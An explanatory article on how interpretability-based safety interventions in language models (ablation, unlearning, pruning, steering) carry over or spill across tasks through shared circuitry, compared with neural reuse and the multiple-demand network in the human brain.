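# Shared circuitry in language models and how far safety interventions transfer

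## What it means for an intervention to target shared circuitry

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on a large amount of text, then train it further to answer questions, decline some requests and avoid false statements. This further training is far from reliable, so researchers have also tried to change models from the inside. They look for the parts or internal signals behind an unwanted behavior, then disable, alter or counteract them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys much of this work, called mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations that produce a network's behavior.

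An intervention on shared circuitry can affect behaviors other than the one it targets. Suppose a developer disables the parts of a model that produce malware. This may have the useful side effect of stopping the model from writing hate speech, or it may leave the model unable to debug an ordinary program. The extent of these side effects may depend on how much circuitry the abilities share. Neuroscientists have long asked the same question about the brain, where some regions become active in many unrelated tasks. The question is easier to test in a language model, because a researcher can disable any part, run the model again and compare the results.

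### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. The vector at any depth is therefore a running sum, and researchers call this sum the *residual stream*. If h₀ is the starting vector, the state after layer ℓ is

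h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where Attn and MLP stand for the outputs of the two kinds of part that every layer contains. Because the stream is a sum, the output of an early part remains available to every later one. For the same reason, a change at one point can alter the input of everything downstream.

Attn is the joint output of several *attention heads*. A head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and adds a blend of information from the relevant tokens to the current token's stream. The *MLP block* (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Golden Gate Bridge. Attention heads bring "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one token's stream, and an MLP block has to combine the two into the idea of that particular bridge.

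An MLP block expands the vector into a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry and shrinks the result back to the original length. Each entry of the longer vector is a *neuron*. Here, *component* means a whole attention head or a whole MLP block, not a single neuron. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models with between 234 and 1,188 components, but between about 229,000 and 350,000 neurons.

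A model's *weights* are the numbers that training sets, and its *activations* are the numbers it computes from those weights on a given input. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for a *direction*, a vector in the space of activations that stands for a concept or behavior. If the direction r has length 1, the dot product x·r measures how strongly an activation x expresses it. According to the widely held superposition hypothesis, models encode more concepts than their activations have dimensions. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and pushing activations along one direction also moves them slightly along others.

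A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the truth of a statement, from a model's activations. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. They hope each direction will represent a single concept instead of mixing several as a neuron would.

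A *circuit* is a set of model parts causally responsible for a behavior. The classic way to find one is to run the model on two inputs that differ in that behavior, copy one part's activation from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for every neuron would take too long, so Li and Subramani used faster estimates of the same effect. In their main analysis, they kept the top 10 percent of parts for each of 1,000 inputs and counted a part in the task's circuit if it was kept for at least half of the inputs.

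Researchers test whether a circuit matters by *ablation*, which means switching off a part or direction and seeing what the model can no longer do. They usually set the part's output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Removing any large set of parts does some harm, so Li and Subramani also ablated random sets of the same size and make-up for comparison.

### Editing, unlearning, pruning and steering

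*Editing* changes a few weights to alter a fact or behavior. ROME, a well-known method, takes a prompt that calls up the fact and scrambles the answer by adding noise to the prompt's representation. It then restores the original output of one MLP block at a time to find the block that does most to bring the answer back. A small change to that block's output weights makes the model give a new answer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes editing in general as minimizing L_target + λL_preserve while changing only selected weights. L_target measures how far the model is from the wanted behavior, L_preserve measures how far it has drifted on other material, and λ sets how much the drift counts.

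*Unlearning* means training or altering a model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen ability. It usually involves two sets of prompts, which *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) defines as a forget set, whose answers the model should lose, and a retain set, whose answers it should keep. A common method raises the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. This method doesn't require deciding beforehand where in the model the knowledge is stored, and in an ordinary model nobody knows that for certain. Boglioni and colleagues point out that testing one localization method against another's results is circular, because it measures only whether the two agree.

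*Pruning* permanently sets weights to zero. Engineers have mostly used it to make models cheaper to run, but Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used it to find the weights that harmful answers depend on. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the model's error on a harmful answer, which estimates how much harder the answer would be to produce without that weight. They also scored the weights on ordinary tasks, and pruned only those that ranked high for harm but not for the ordinary tasks. The model needs these weights to produce harmful answers, but they are not enough by themselves, because the model collapses if all the others are zeroed. This kind of search finds a critical part of a mechanism, and the rest of that mechanism may be involved in nearly everything the model does.

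*Steering* leaves the weights alone and adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, to push its behavior one way. Researchers commonly average the activations on prompts that bring out a behavior, average them again on prompts that do not, and take the difference as the direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, use two operations on such a direction, with r scaled to length 1. Adding it strengthens the behavior, and the number α sets how hard the push is:

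x′ = x + αr.

Projecting it out removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

x′ = x − (x·r)r.

If an activation is x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), adding αr with α = 2 gives (5, 4), while projecting r out of x gives (0, 4). Both operations leave the 4 unchanged because it lies at right angles to r. Projection thus ablates a direction, just as switching off a component ablates that component.

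### Reach and spillover

*Reach* is how far an intervention carries over to forms of the target behavior that weren't used to build it. *Spillover* is its effect on behaviors that nobody meant to change. Both ideas have other names in the unlearning literature. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms generalizability and locality, while *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls the corresponding failures under-forgetting and over-forgetting.

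One of Peleg and colleagues' tests concerns the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. After unlearning, a model may be unable to say how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart, yet still give the number when the question mentions only a disaster in January 1986, which is a failure of reach. Several models also lost the ability to identify the first letter to appear a second time in the word "Challenger", an example of spillover.

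Shared circuitry can extend an intervention's reach or increase its side effects, depending on which behaviors share it. If the various forms of a harmful behavior use the same components, disabling those components for one form should weaken the others. If the harmful behavior shares components with a benign ability, the same intervention should damage that ability. The size of one overlap does not determine the size of the other, so four cases are possible. In the best case for safety, all forms of the harm share a mechanism that benign abilities do not use. If benign abilities also use it, the intervention works broadly but does them serious damage. If each form of harm has its own mechanism, which benign abilities do not use, interventions are safe but narrow, and a developer needs one for every form. In the worst case, the forms of harm share little with each other and much with useful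 abilities, so interventions are both narrow and damaging.

Outcomes of all four kinds appear in the results of Peleg and colleagues, although they did not measure circuits. They started with a small Llama model that could give each of 25 facts about the disaster in response to at least one question, and that answered 51 percent of the questions it should still be able to answer after unlearning. They trained it with several unlearning methods on questions from an older benchmark. After RMU, which redirects the activations at one layer, the model could still give all 25 facts, and its score on the questions it should still answer was 47 percent. NPO, a method adapted from preference training, left 24 facts and lowered that score to 41 percent. GradDiff, the common method of raising error on one set and holding it down on the other, left only four facts but lowered the score to 24 percent.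 JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues designed, left one fact and a score of 47 percent.

Circuitry cannot fully explain these differences, since all the methods started from the same model. When Peleg and colleagues trained GradDiff on a more careful set of questions, the model retained one fact and 45 percent of the other answers. A fair test of the effect of shared circuitry has to hold the method and its training data fixed.

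### An example with 100 units

The usual measure of *overlap* between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. A unit may be a component, a neuron or a weight. Suppose the circuits for malware, hate speech and debugging have 100 units each. If the malware and hate-speech circuits share 60 units, they contain 140 distinct units in total, so the index is 60/140 = 0.43. If the malware and debugging circuits share 5 units, the index is 5/195 = 0.03, and if they share 60, it is also 0.43. In a model of 1,000 units, two circuits of 100 units picked at random would share about 10, for an index of 0.05, so an index of 0.03 is not evidence of shared circuitry.

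Suppose an intervention disables all 100 units of the malware circuit, and each ability suffers in proportion to the share of its own circuit that is disabled. The table also includes the two cases in which malware and hate speech share only 5 units.

| Units malware shares with hate speech | Units malware shares with debugging | Loss of malware | Loss of hate speech (reach) | Loss of debugging (spillover) |
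|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 100% | 60% | 5% |
| 60 | 60 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 60 | 100% | 5% | 60% |

The losses follow the fraction of the affected circuit that is shared, not the Jaccard index, and the two can differ considerably. Here, the index is 0.43 but the loss is 60 percent. The gap can be wider when the circuits differ in size. A circuit of 20 units that lies wholly inside the 100-unit malware circuit has an index of only 20/100 = 0.20, but its loss would be 100 percent.

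A developer can also exclude from the intervention any unit that debugging needs, as Orgad and colleagues did with the weights that ranked high for ordinary tasks. In the cases where malware and hate speech share 60 units, if debugging needs only 5 of the malware units, the developer disables the other 95. Malware then loses 95 percent of its units, hate speech loses between 55 and 60 percent, and debugging loses none.

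If debugging needs 60 of the 100 malware units, only 40 remain to disable, and malware itself keeps more than half of its circuit. The effect on hate speech depends on how many units all three circuits share, which the overlaps between pairs of circuits do not determine. Hate speech and debugging each use 60 of the malware units, so they have between 20 and 60 of those units in common. If they have 20 in common, all 40 of the disabled units belong to the hate-speech circuit, which loses 40 percent of its units. If they have 60 in common, none of the disabled units do, and the intervention does not affect hate speech. Leaving out the units that the benign ability needs protects that ability in every version of the example, but where sharing is heavy it makes the intervention weaker and possibly narrower.

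All of this assumes that damage is proportional to overlap, which needs testing and which there are good reasons to doubt. Models often have more than one route to the same result, and Barez and colleagues caution in their 2026 survey that a behavior can survive the removal of information it normally depends on. An ability with a spare route might still work after losing 60 units. Another might fail after losing only five, if everything else in its circuit depends on them. Orgad and colleagues sharply reduced harmful answers by pruning between 0.0005 and 0.001 percent of a model's weights, so a few weights can have a large effect.

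Two abilities can also look entangled or separate depending on the unit counted. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap between tasks when they counted whole components and almost none when they counted neurons. They add that their results apply less directly to interventions on directions. Two behaviors may use orthogonal directions in the same MLP block, in which case a push along one adds nothing along the other. If the directions are instead unit vectors with a dot product of 0.5, adding α times one also adds 0.5α along the other. For steering, the angle between directions therefore replaces the count of shared units as the measure of overlap. It is just as doubtful here that side effects grow in proportion to overlap, because later layers respond nonlinearly to the push.

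## Neural reuse and the multiple-demand network in the brain

In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca announced that speech was located in the left frontal lobe. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much of the brain is specialized in this way and how much serves many purposes. Some regions respond to faces or language and little else, while others become active during almost any difficult task. There is also evidence that many regions contribute to several quite different abilities, working with a different set of regions for each.

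These possibilities imply different effects of brain damage. A lesion, an area of damaged tissue, is the closest human equivalent of an ablation, so studies of patients with lesions can test whether abilities that seem to share a region also fail together.

### Anderson's theory of neural reuse

Anderson (2010) argued in *Neural reuse* that brain circuits established for one purpose commonly acquire other uses, often while keeping the first. This can happen during evolution or as a person develops. Neural reuse requires no injury or loss of the original function, unlike the reassignment of brain tissue after an injury, which neuroscientists already knew about. The circuit itself may hardly change, since new connections to other circuits can be enough to give it a new role.

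Short-term memory, for example, seems to reuse circuits for speech. People often remember a telephone number by repeating it silently, and brain scans during such tasks show activity in regions that normally help to produce speech. People also remember less if they have to speak while holding items in mind. Similarly, a circuit for awareness of the fingers also seems to contribute to thinking about numbers. Anderson suggests that it might work as a set of storage slots that both abilities could use. The theory distinguishes a part's *working*, the simple operation it performs, from its *uses*, the abilities it contributes to, and holds that a part gains uses while its working stays much the same.

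Anderson's version of the theory starts from the observation that evolution may often favor reusing an existing part over building a new one. If so, a typical brain region should serve many kinds of task, and older regions should serve more because they have been available for longer. Newer abilities should draw on more regions, scattered more widely, because useful parts already existed all over the brain when they arose.

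To test the first prediction, Anderson collected 1,469 experiments that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Each experiment subtracted activity during a control task from activity during the task of interest. An experiment on reading, for instance, might subtract the activity seen when people look at meaningless shapes, to remove activity due to basic vision. The experiments covered 11 domains: carrying out, inhibiting and observing actions, vision, hearing, attention, emotion, language, mathematics, memory and reasoning.

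When Anderson divided the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into 66 regions, the average region was active in 9.09 of the 11 domains. With a finer division into 998 regions, the 968 that were active at all averaged 4.32 domains, and 91.8 percent of them were active in at least two. The lower average does not prove that small regions are more specialized, because each had far fewer chances to be counted as active in any given domain. The data contained 10,701 spots of activity, or about 11 for each small region and 160 for each large one.

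Evidence for the second prediction is weaker. Researchers do not agree on which regions are older, so Anderson assumed that age increases toward the back of the brain, and admitted this was an oversimplification. Regions farther back were indeed active in more domains, but the correlation was only −0.31, which means position accounted for about 10 percent of the variation.

The third prediction had better support. Language, which evolved recently, had the most scattered activity of the eight domains, followed by reasoning, memory, emotion, mental imagery, visual perception, action and attention. Language differed statistically significantly from the last three, but not from reasoning or memory. Anderson also takes the scatter as evidence that a brain region can't do just any job. Longer connections use more energy, so if any region could do any job, new abilities would have used regions close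 together.

Anderson looked at which brain regions tended to be active together and found a distinctive pattern for each domain. Two abilities might therefore use many of the same regions but link them differently.

### How much of the reuse is real?

Anderson's counts combine results from different people and assign each spot of activity to the nearest region, so two tasks can fall in one region without using the same tissue. Broca's area, one of Anderson's main examples, is active during language and also when people prepare movements, recognize actions, imagine human motion or listen to music. But *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area* (Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher, 2012) analyzed each person's scans separately and found one part that was quite specific to language, surrounded by a more general part. Some of the apparent reuse in Broca's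 area comes from treating these two neighboring parts as one region. Nobody knows how much of the total reuse in Anderson's data has the same explanation.

Another objection is that reuse is common but is not a principle. *Reuse in the brain and elsewhere* (2010), a commentary published with Anderson's article, points out that reuse also occurs in chemistry, genetics, physics and linguistics. Languages, for example, reuse speech sounds in different combinations, which the commentary attributes to particular facts about how people produce, perceive and learn speech. Cases of neural reuse may likewise have separate causes, which would make them "a fortuitous set of converging phenomena".

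Anderson argues that a general theory is needed because reuse is too widespread for narrower explanations. Several of those explanations concern only sensory and motor circuits. They propose, for instance, that people understand the word "grasp" by reactivating circuits that control grasping. But 196 of the small regions were not active in any perception or action task, and 73 percent of these were still active in two or more domains. This is good evidence that reuse extends beyond the senses and movement, but it doesn't answer the commentary's objection because it doesn't show that all the cases have one cause.

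### The multiple-demand network

The neuroscientist John Duncan coined the name *multiple-demand network* for a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that become active in many different demanding tasks. In 2010 he proposed that these regions organize behavior by dividing a goal into a series of smaller tasks. They hold the information needed for the current step, keep it separate from other steps, and reorganize quickly when the person moves on. A driver whose car has broken down, for example, has to think of possible causes, check them in turn and remember which ones have been ruled out.

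The multiple-demand network also becomes active during standard tests of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems when earlier learning is of little help. Such a general-purpose network could explain how people manage tasks for which they have no specialized brain circuits, either evolved or learned.

Most of the early evidence came from averaging over many people or pooling studies, and both can make separate regions appear to overlap. Suppose that in everyone, one task activates a spot just in front of the spot for another, but the pair sits farther forward in some people than in others. The average map may show the two tasks overlapping even though they don't overlap in any individual.

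Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, looked for overlap within individuals instead. Forty people read sentences and strings of made-up words, and after each one decided whether a particular word had appeared. The made-up words were harder to remember. For each person, the researchers marked the voxels (small blocks of the brain image) that were more active for the made-up words than for the sentences. They then measured how those voxels responded to the hard and easy versions of six other tasks, each performed by 13 to 16 of the participants. One task was mental addition. Two tested memory, one for locations on a grid and the other for a series of digits. In the other three, people had to ignore misleading information, as when the word "blue" appears in green and the correct answer is "green".

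The tasks differed in their materials and the mental operations they required, yet most of the 18 regions responded more to the hard version in at least six of the seven tasks. The exceptions were two regions toward the front of the frontal lobes and one in the left anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain. The overlap also held for individual voxels, with at least half of the marked voxels in these regions, on average, showing the effect in the other tasks.

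Not all of the brain shows this pattern. Fedorenko and colleagues did not find it in the temporal poles, which they used for comparison. Language regions respond weakly or not at all to the same demanding tasks, although some lie right beside the multiple-demand network. The *default mode network*, another widespread set of regions, becomes less active when a task is demanding.

Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, mapped the network more precisely with scans of 449 people. They divided each hemisphere into 180 areas and located those areas separately in each person, using the thickness, structure, connections and activity of the cortex. Then they compared activity in three pairs of conditions:

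- deciding whether a picture matched the one shown two pictures earlier, against deciding whether it matched a fixed target
- a harder reasoning problem about shapes and textures, against an easier one
- spoken arithmetic problems, against spoken stories

Ten areas in each hemisphere formed a core. They responded strongly in all three comparisons and were strongly connected to each other. Another 17 formed a surrounding group with weaker shared activity. The core is about 6 percent of the areas in a hemisphere, and the whole network is 15 percent. Assem and colleagues also found modest differences in how strongly each area responded to the three comparisons, so the areas are not interchangeable.

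In *Precise Topology of Adjacent Domain-General and Sensory-Biased Regions in the Human Brain*, Assem, Shashidhara and colleagues (2021) later gave 37 people a memory task with pictures and another with sounds. Within the multiple-demand network, activity increased with difficulty in an essentially identical way for both tasks. Immediately beside the network were alternating patches that responded more strongly to either pictures or sounds. The researchers suggest that these patches pass information into and out of the network's general core.

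Shashidhara, Assem and colleagues (2024), in *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network*, reanalyzed data from the same experiment and compared fine patterns of activity during three tasks, in which people remembered pictures, switched between rules or withheld a response. The patterns in multiple-demand regions differed clearly between tasks, even though all three activate the network. Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*, found that patterns there also depend on whether people apply a rule to something they see or something they hear. The amount of sharing depends on the scale at which researchers look, as it does with components and neurons in language models. A stroke that destroys the tissue carrying these patterns would still disrupt all of them at once.

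### Why activity does not show necessity

A brain region can be active during a task that the person could perform without it. The region may only receive information about the task, or it may do something useful that another region could do instead. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of language. Scans often show activity in both hemispheres when people use language, but studies of brain damage commonly place language in the left.

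The same gap appears in research on how people understand sentences. Caplan (2014), in *Commentary on "The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension"*, discusses Fedorenko's questions about when the brain's general control mechanisms become engaged during comprehension and whether comprehension needs them. Scans can directly show when the mechanisms are engaged, but determining whether comprehension needs them requires finding out what happens when they are missing or impaired.

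Scans can also miss regions that a task requires. Subtracting brain activity during an easy version of a task from activity during a hard version removes whatever both versions require equally. If both show numbers on a screen, the visual cortex may disappear from the result, even though a person who could not see the numbers would fail either version.

Lesions provide more direct but crude evidence that a region is necessary for a function. Stroke damage follows blood vessels rather than the borders between functional regions, so it often affects neighboring regions together, and one may seem essential only because the other is. Researchers also often test patients years after the injury, when the brain may have partly compensated for the loss.

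### What damage should do under three pictures of the brain

The evidence from scans is consistent with three broad accounts of how the brain might be organized, which differ in how losing one part would affect a patient.

| Organization of the brain | Expected effect of damage to one part |
|---|---|
| Dedicated modules | One ability suffers and the others survive. |
| A general-purpose core with specialized regions around it | Damage to the core weakens many demanding tasks, especially unfamiliar ones. Damage elsewhere weakens a particular ability. |
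| Parts reused in different combinations | Every ability that needs the part suffers, even if those abilities seem unrelated. An ability with many scattered parts is vulnerable in many places. |

Neuropsychologists have often looked for a *double dissociation*, in which one lesion impairs ability A and spares B, while another impairs B and spares A. Max Coltheart treated anatomical modules as a basic assumption of the field, reasoning that double dissociations both require and support them. If that were right, the many known double dissociations would count against neural reuse. Anderson replies that a local lesion can cause a specific deficit even in a system without modules. Patients known for a single deficit also often turn out to have several.

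A double dissociation shows that two abilities differ somewhere, but not that they use separate modules. Suppose reading needs parts 1, 2 and 3, while arithmetic needs parts 2, 3 and 4. Damage to part 1 impairs only reading, damage to part 4 impairs only arithmetic, and damage to part 2 impairs both. A researcher who saw only one patient with damage to part 1 and one with damage to part 4 would find a perfect double dissociation, even though the abilities share two of their three parts.

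### Evidence from patients with lesions

Fluid intelligence is a natural test of the general-purpose core. Frontal lobe damage can reduce it, but the frontal lobes contain both multiple-demand and language regions, and some researchers regard language as the foundation of complex thought. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two systems' contributions in 80 patients with long-standing lesions.

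They first used scans of healthy people to estimate how likely each voxel was to belong to each network. The map of the multiple-demand network came from 63 people and the language map from 220. For each patient, the researchers then calculated a weighted volume of damage,

V = v × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ),

where v is the volume of a voxel, n is the number of damaged voxels, and each p is the proportion of healthy people in whom that voxel was active. A damaged voxel that belonged to the language network in 30 percent of healthy people, for instance, added 0.3 of its volume to the language total. The researchers estimated the loss of fluid intelligence by comparing a patient's scores on two sets of puzzles with the scores they would expect from the patient's age and estimated intelligence before the injury.

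Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network tended to lose more fluid intelligence (r = −0.30), while damage to the language network had no detectable relationship with that loss (r = 0.04). Woolgar and colleagues also measured verbal fluency by asking patients to produce as many words as they could beginning with F, A or S. After they adjusted the fluency scores for fluid intelligence, damage to the language network predicted worse fluency (r = −0.28), but damage to the multiple-demand network did not.

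This double dissociation between the two networks supports the idea of a general core with specialized neighbors, and it fits what brain scans show. But the relationships are modest. With a correlation of −0.30, damage to the multiple-demand network accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in the loss of fluid intelligence. The study also excluded patients with obvious aphasia, a severe impairment of language, so it provides little evidence about the effects of the most disabling language lesions.

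A larger study casts doubt on the role of the network as a whole. Cipolotti and colleagues gave 227 patients and 165 healthy people 12 problems that involved completing patterns of geometric figures. Healthy people solved an average of 8.7, patients with damage to the right frontal lobe 6.5, and those with damage to the left frontal lobe 7.7. Patients with damage elsewhere solved about 8.1 and did not differ reliably from healthy people. If the parietal part of the multiple-demand network were as important as the frontal part, damage there should have lowered scores more.

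Cipolotti and colleagues then compared 153 patients whose lesions touched the network with 23 whose lesions did not. The two groups performed about equally well, and the extent of damage to the network did not predict scores. They also questioned an earlier analysis of Woolgar's 80 patients. Among the 44 with purely frontal lesions, damage to the network no longer predicted fluid intelligence once that analysis controlled for damage elsewhere in the brain.

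These results weaken the claim that the whole network supports fluid intelligence, but Cipolotti and colleagues acknowledge that they do not refute it. A group of 23 patients is small for such a comparison. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured extent differently from Woolgar, using the percentage of the lesion that fell inside the network. By that measure, a lesion of 2 cubic centimeters wholly inside the network scores 100 percent, while one of 40 cubic centimeters that lies half inside scores only 50 percent despite destroying ten times as much of the network. In a separate analysis, damage to one part of the network in the right frontal lobe predicted lower test scores. The disagreement may therefore be mainly about whether all parts of the network matter equally.

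Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, supported Woolgar's conclusion about fluid intelligence. In 32 patients, a larger volume of damage to the network was associated with lower scores on a standard intelligence test (r = −0.53). The correlation was still −0.39 without the nine patients who had taken part in earlier research by Woolgar and others. However, Duncan worked on both studies, so this is not a replication by an independent group.

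The study mainly aimed to examine tasks closer to everyday life. In one, patients imagined that they were at a job interview in a hotel and had nine minutes to divide equally among three sorting jobs. Their total deviation from an equal division averaged 335 seconds, compared with 158 for healthy people. In another, they answered questions about short stories that described social and practical problems. A more conventional test measured how well they could switch tasks after repeating the same one many times. Patients did worse than healthy people on all three.

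Lower fluid intelligence did not explain these difficulties, because patients still did worse than healthy people after Smith and colleagues adjusted for intelligence scores. Damage to the multiple-demand network did not predict the difficulties, nor did damage to the default mode network. The six patients who did worst relative to their intelligence scores had lesions in widely scattered places. Patients who did badly on one task did not generally do badly on the others, which suggests that the tasks do not all depend on a single shared part of the brain.

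Smith and colleagues suggest that everyday tasks are sensitive to brain damage because they combine so many abilities, any of which can fail. If so, the multiple-demand network may well contribute to these tasks, but damage to it predicts little because so many other lesions also impair them. With only 32 patients, the study could also have missed a moderate effect of either network. The scattered lesions are expected if the brain reuses its parts in different combinations, but they would also fit a brain made of dedicated modules if each everyday task needed enough of them.

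## Do language models share circuitry across tasks

Whether two tasks in a language model appear to share circuitry depends on the size of the parts researchers compare. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks can overlap heavily even when the tasks have little in common, but the most important individual neurons tend to matter for one kind of task.

An early study, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. In one, the prompt is something like "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", and the model should continue with "Anna". In the other, the prompt lists colored objects, and the model should name the color of one of them. According to Li and Subramani, the circuits for the two tasks shared 78 percent of their attention heads.

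The circuits might overlap because both tasks require the model to find the right item in a text, and it does this in the same way each time. They might also overlap because they contain heads that every task needs. Comparing two similar tasks cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers would also need to compare unrelated tasks, using a method fast enough to find circuits for all of them.

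### How attribution patching works

The classic way to find a circuit is to copy one part's activation from one run of the model into another and measure the effect, which takes a separate run for every part. *Attribution patching* estimates this effect for all the parts at once. It starts with pairs of nearly identical prompts that have different correct answers. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) give the example of "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and "The key on the table", which calls for "is".

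The researchers run the model on both prompts and record the activation of every neuron. They also calculate each neuron's gradient, which is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer would change if that neuron's activation rose slightly. One backward pass through the network provides all the gradients. A neuron's score is then

score = (z_original − z_alternative) × ∂L/∂z,

where z is the neuron's activation on each prompt and L measures how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is".

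Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its gradient is 0.5. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. Another neuron with the same activations but a gradient of 0 scores 0, because it responds to the difference between the prompts without affecting the verb. A neuron with a gradient of 0.5 also scores 0 if its activation is 3 on both prompts. The model may still need that neuron, perhaps to signal that a verb should come next. Comparing paired prompts misses any components that are equally active in both, as subtraction does in brain scans.

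The researchers combine the scores from many pairs and keep the highest-ranking neurons. The same calculation works for a whole head or MLP block, whose output is a vector instead of a single number.

These scores are estimates, because a gradient is the slope at one point and the slope may change between one activation and the other. If the slope is flat where the researchers measure it, an important part can get a score near zero. Li and Subramani therefore used two refinements. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts. *Relevance patching* replaces the gradient with a signal that divides credit for the answer among the parts of each layer, keeping the total constant from layer to layer.

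The last step is to ablate the chosen parts and check whether performance falls. Li and Subramani set the parts to zero in their main analysis. Han and colleagues instead gave each neuron the activation it would have had on the alternative prompt. This keeps the activations realistic but pushes the model toward the wrong answer, so it can lower performance much more than removing the neuron's contribution would.

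### Whole components serve unrelated tasks

Li and Subramani wanted to distinguish the parts of a model needed for one task from those needed for every task. They tested five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with at most about 4 billion weights, on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the task with two names that Merullo and colleagues used, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and an easier and a harder set of science exam questions.

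Their main measure was the *specificity gap*. For a task A, it is

gap(A) = (loss on A from ablating A's circuit) − (average loss on A from ablating the other tasks' circuits),

with losses in percentage points of accuracy. If ablating the addition circuit costs the model 60 points on addition, and ablating the other five circuits costs it an average of 55 points on addition, the gap is 5 points. A gap near zero means that a task suffers as much from losing another task's circuit as from losing its own.

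| Unit | Gap with integrated gradients | Gap with relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The 5.4-point gap comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points. The other three models had gaps between −1.0 and 1.1. The component circuits from relevance patching are also weaker evidence, because ablating them did only slightly more damage than ablating random components. Ablating the component circuits from integrated gradients did clear damage, but to nearly every task.

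With that method, the component circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Some of this overlap was unavoidable because the models have few MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 26, compared with 208 attention heads. A typical circuit in that model contained about 22 of the blocks, and any two sets of 22 out of 26 must share at least 18. The overlap was lower in the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits included more heads, but it was still far greater than chance.

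Li and Subramani tested whether the remaining differences between circuits mattered by separately ablating the components that two tasks shared and those that belonged to only one. Ablating the shared components did the most damage to every task except addition. Ablating the exclusive components generally hurt other tasks about as much as their own. But ablating those exclusive to the addition circuit removed 95 percent of the model's accuracy on addition and an average of 25 percent on the other tasks, so some components can be quite specialized.

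In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads that seem to have general roles. One directs about 76 percent of its attention to a marker at the beginning of the text and 10 percent to the body of the prompt. Another concentrates on whatever the task is about, such as the digits in an addition problem or the names in a sentence. The third divides its attention between the marker and the body of the prompt. Li and Subramani did not analyze what the 14 MLP blocks do.

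These findings make the 78 percent overlap that Merullo and colleagues found weaker evidence of a shared algorithm. Their two tasks may well share one, but we would also expect a high overlap if both circuits contained the model's general-purpose parts.

Any single overlap figure is hard to interpret because the choice of method can affect a circuit more than the choice of task does. When Li and Subramani applied their two methods to the same task, the component circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between different tasks under integrated gradients. For neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an index of 0.16. But the main contrast, that neurons are much more specific than components, holds under both methods and also when the researchers replace activations with averages instead of zeros.

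In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) searched, for each task, for the smallest set of connections between components that preserved at least 85 percent of the model's performance when every other connection carried activations from the alternative prompt. Across ten tasks and five models, the median Jaccard index was only 0.11. Yet every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks, which the researchers describe as a backbone. Two tasks can therefore use the same blocks but rely on different connections between them.

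Hanna and colleagues also found low overlap between most tasks when they counted whole components. This is harder to reconcile with the overlap of 0.56 that Li and Subramani found. The two studies used mostly different models and tasks, and different rules for deciding how many parts to include. Any of these differences could contribute to the discrepancy.

### Neurons specialize by domain

Han and colleagues asked whether neurons specialize in kinds of task that correspond to separate networks in the human brain. They put together 46 tasks in four domains:

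- language, such as making verbs agree with their subjects
- formal reasoning, which included arithmetic, logic and computer code
- physical reasoning, such as predicting whether an object will float
- social reasoning, such as working out how someone feels

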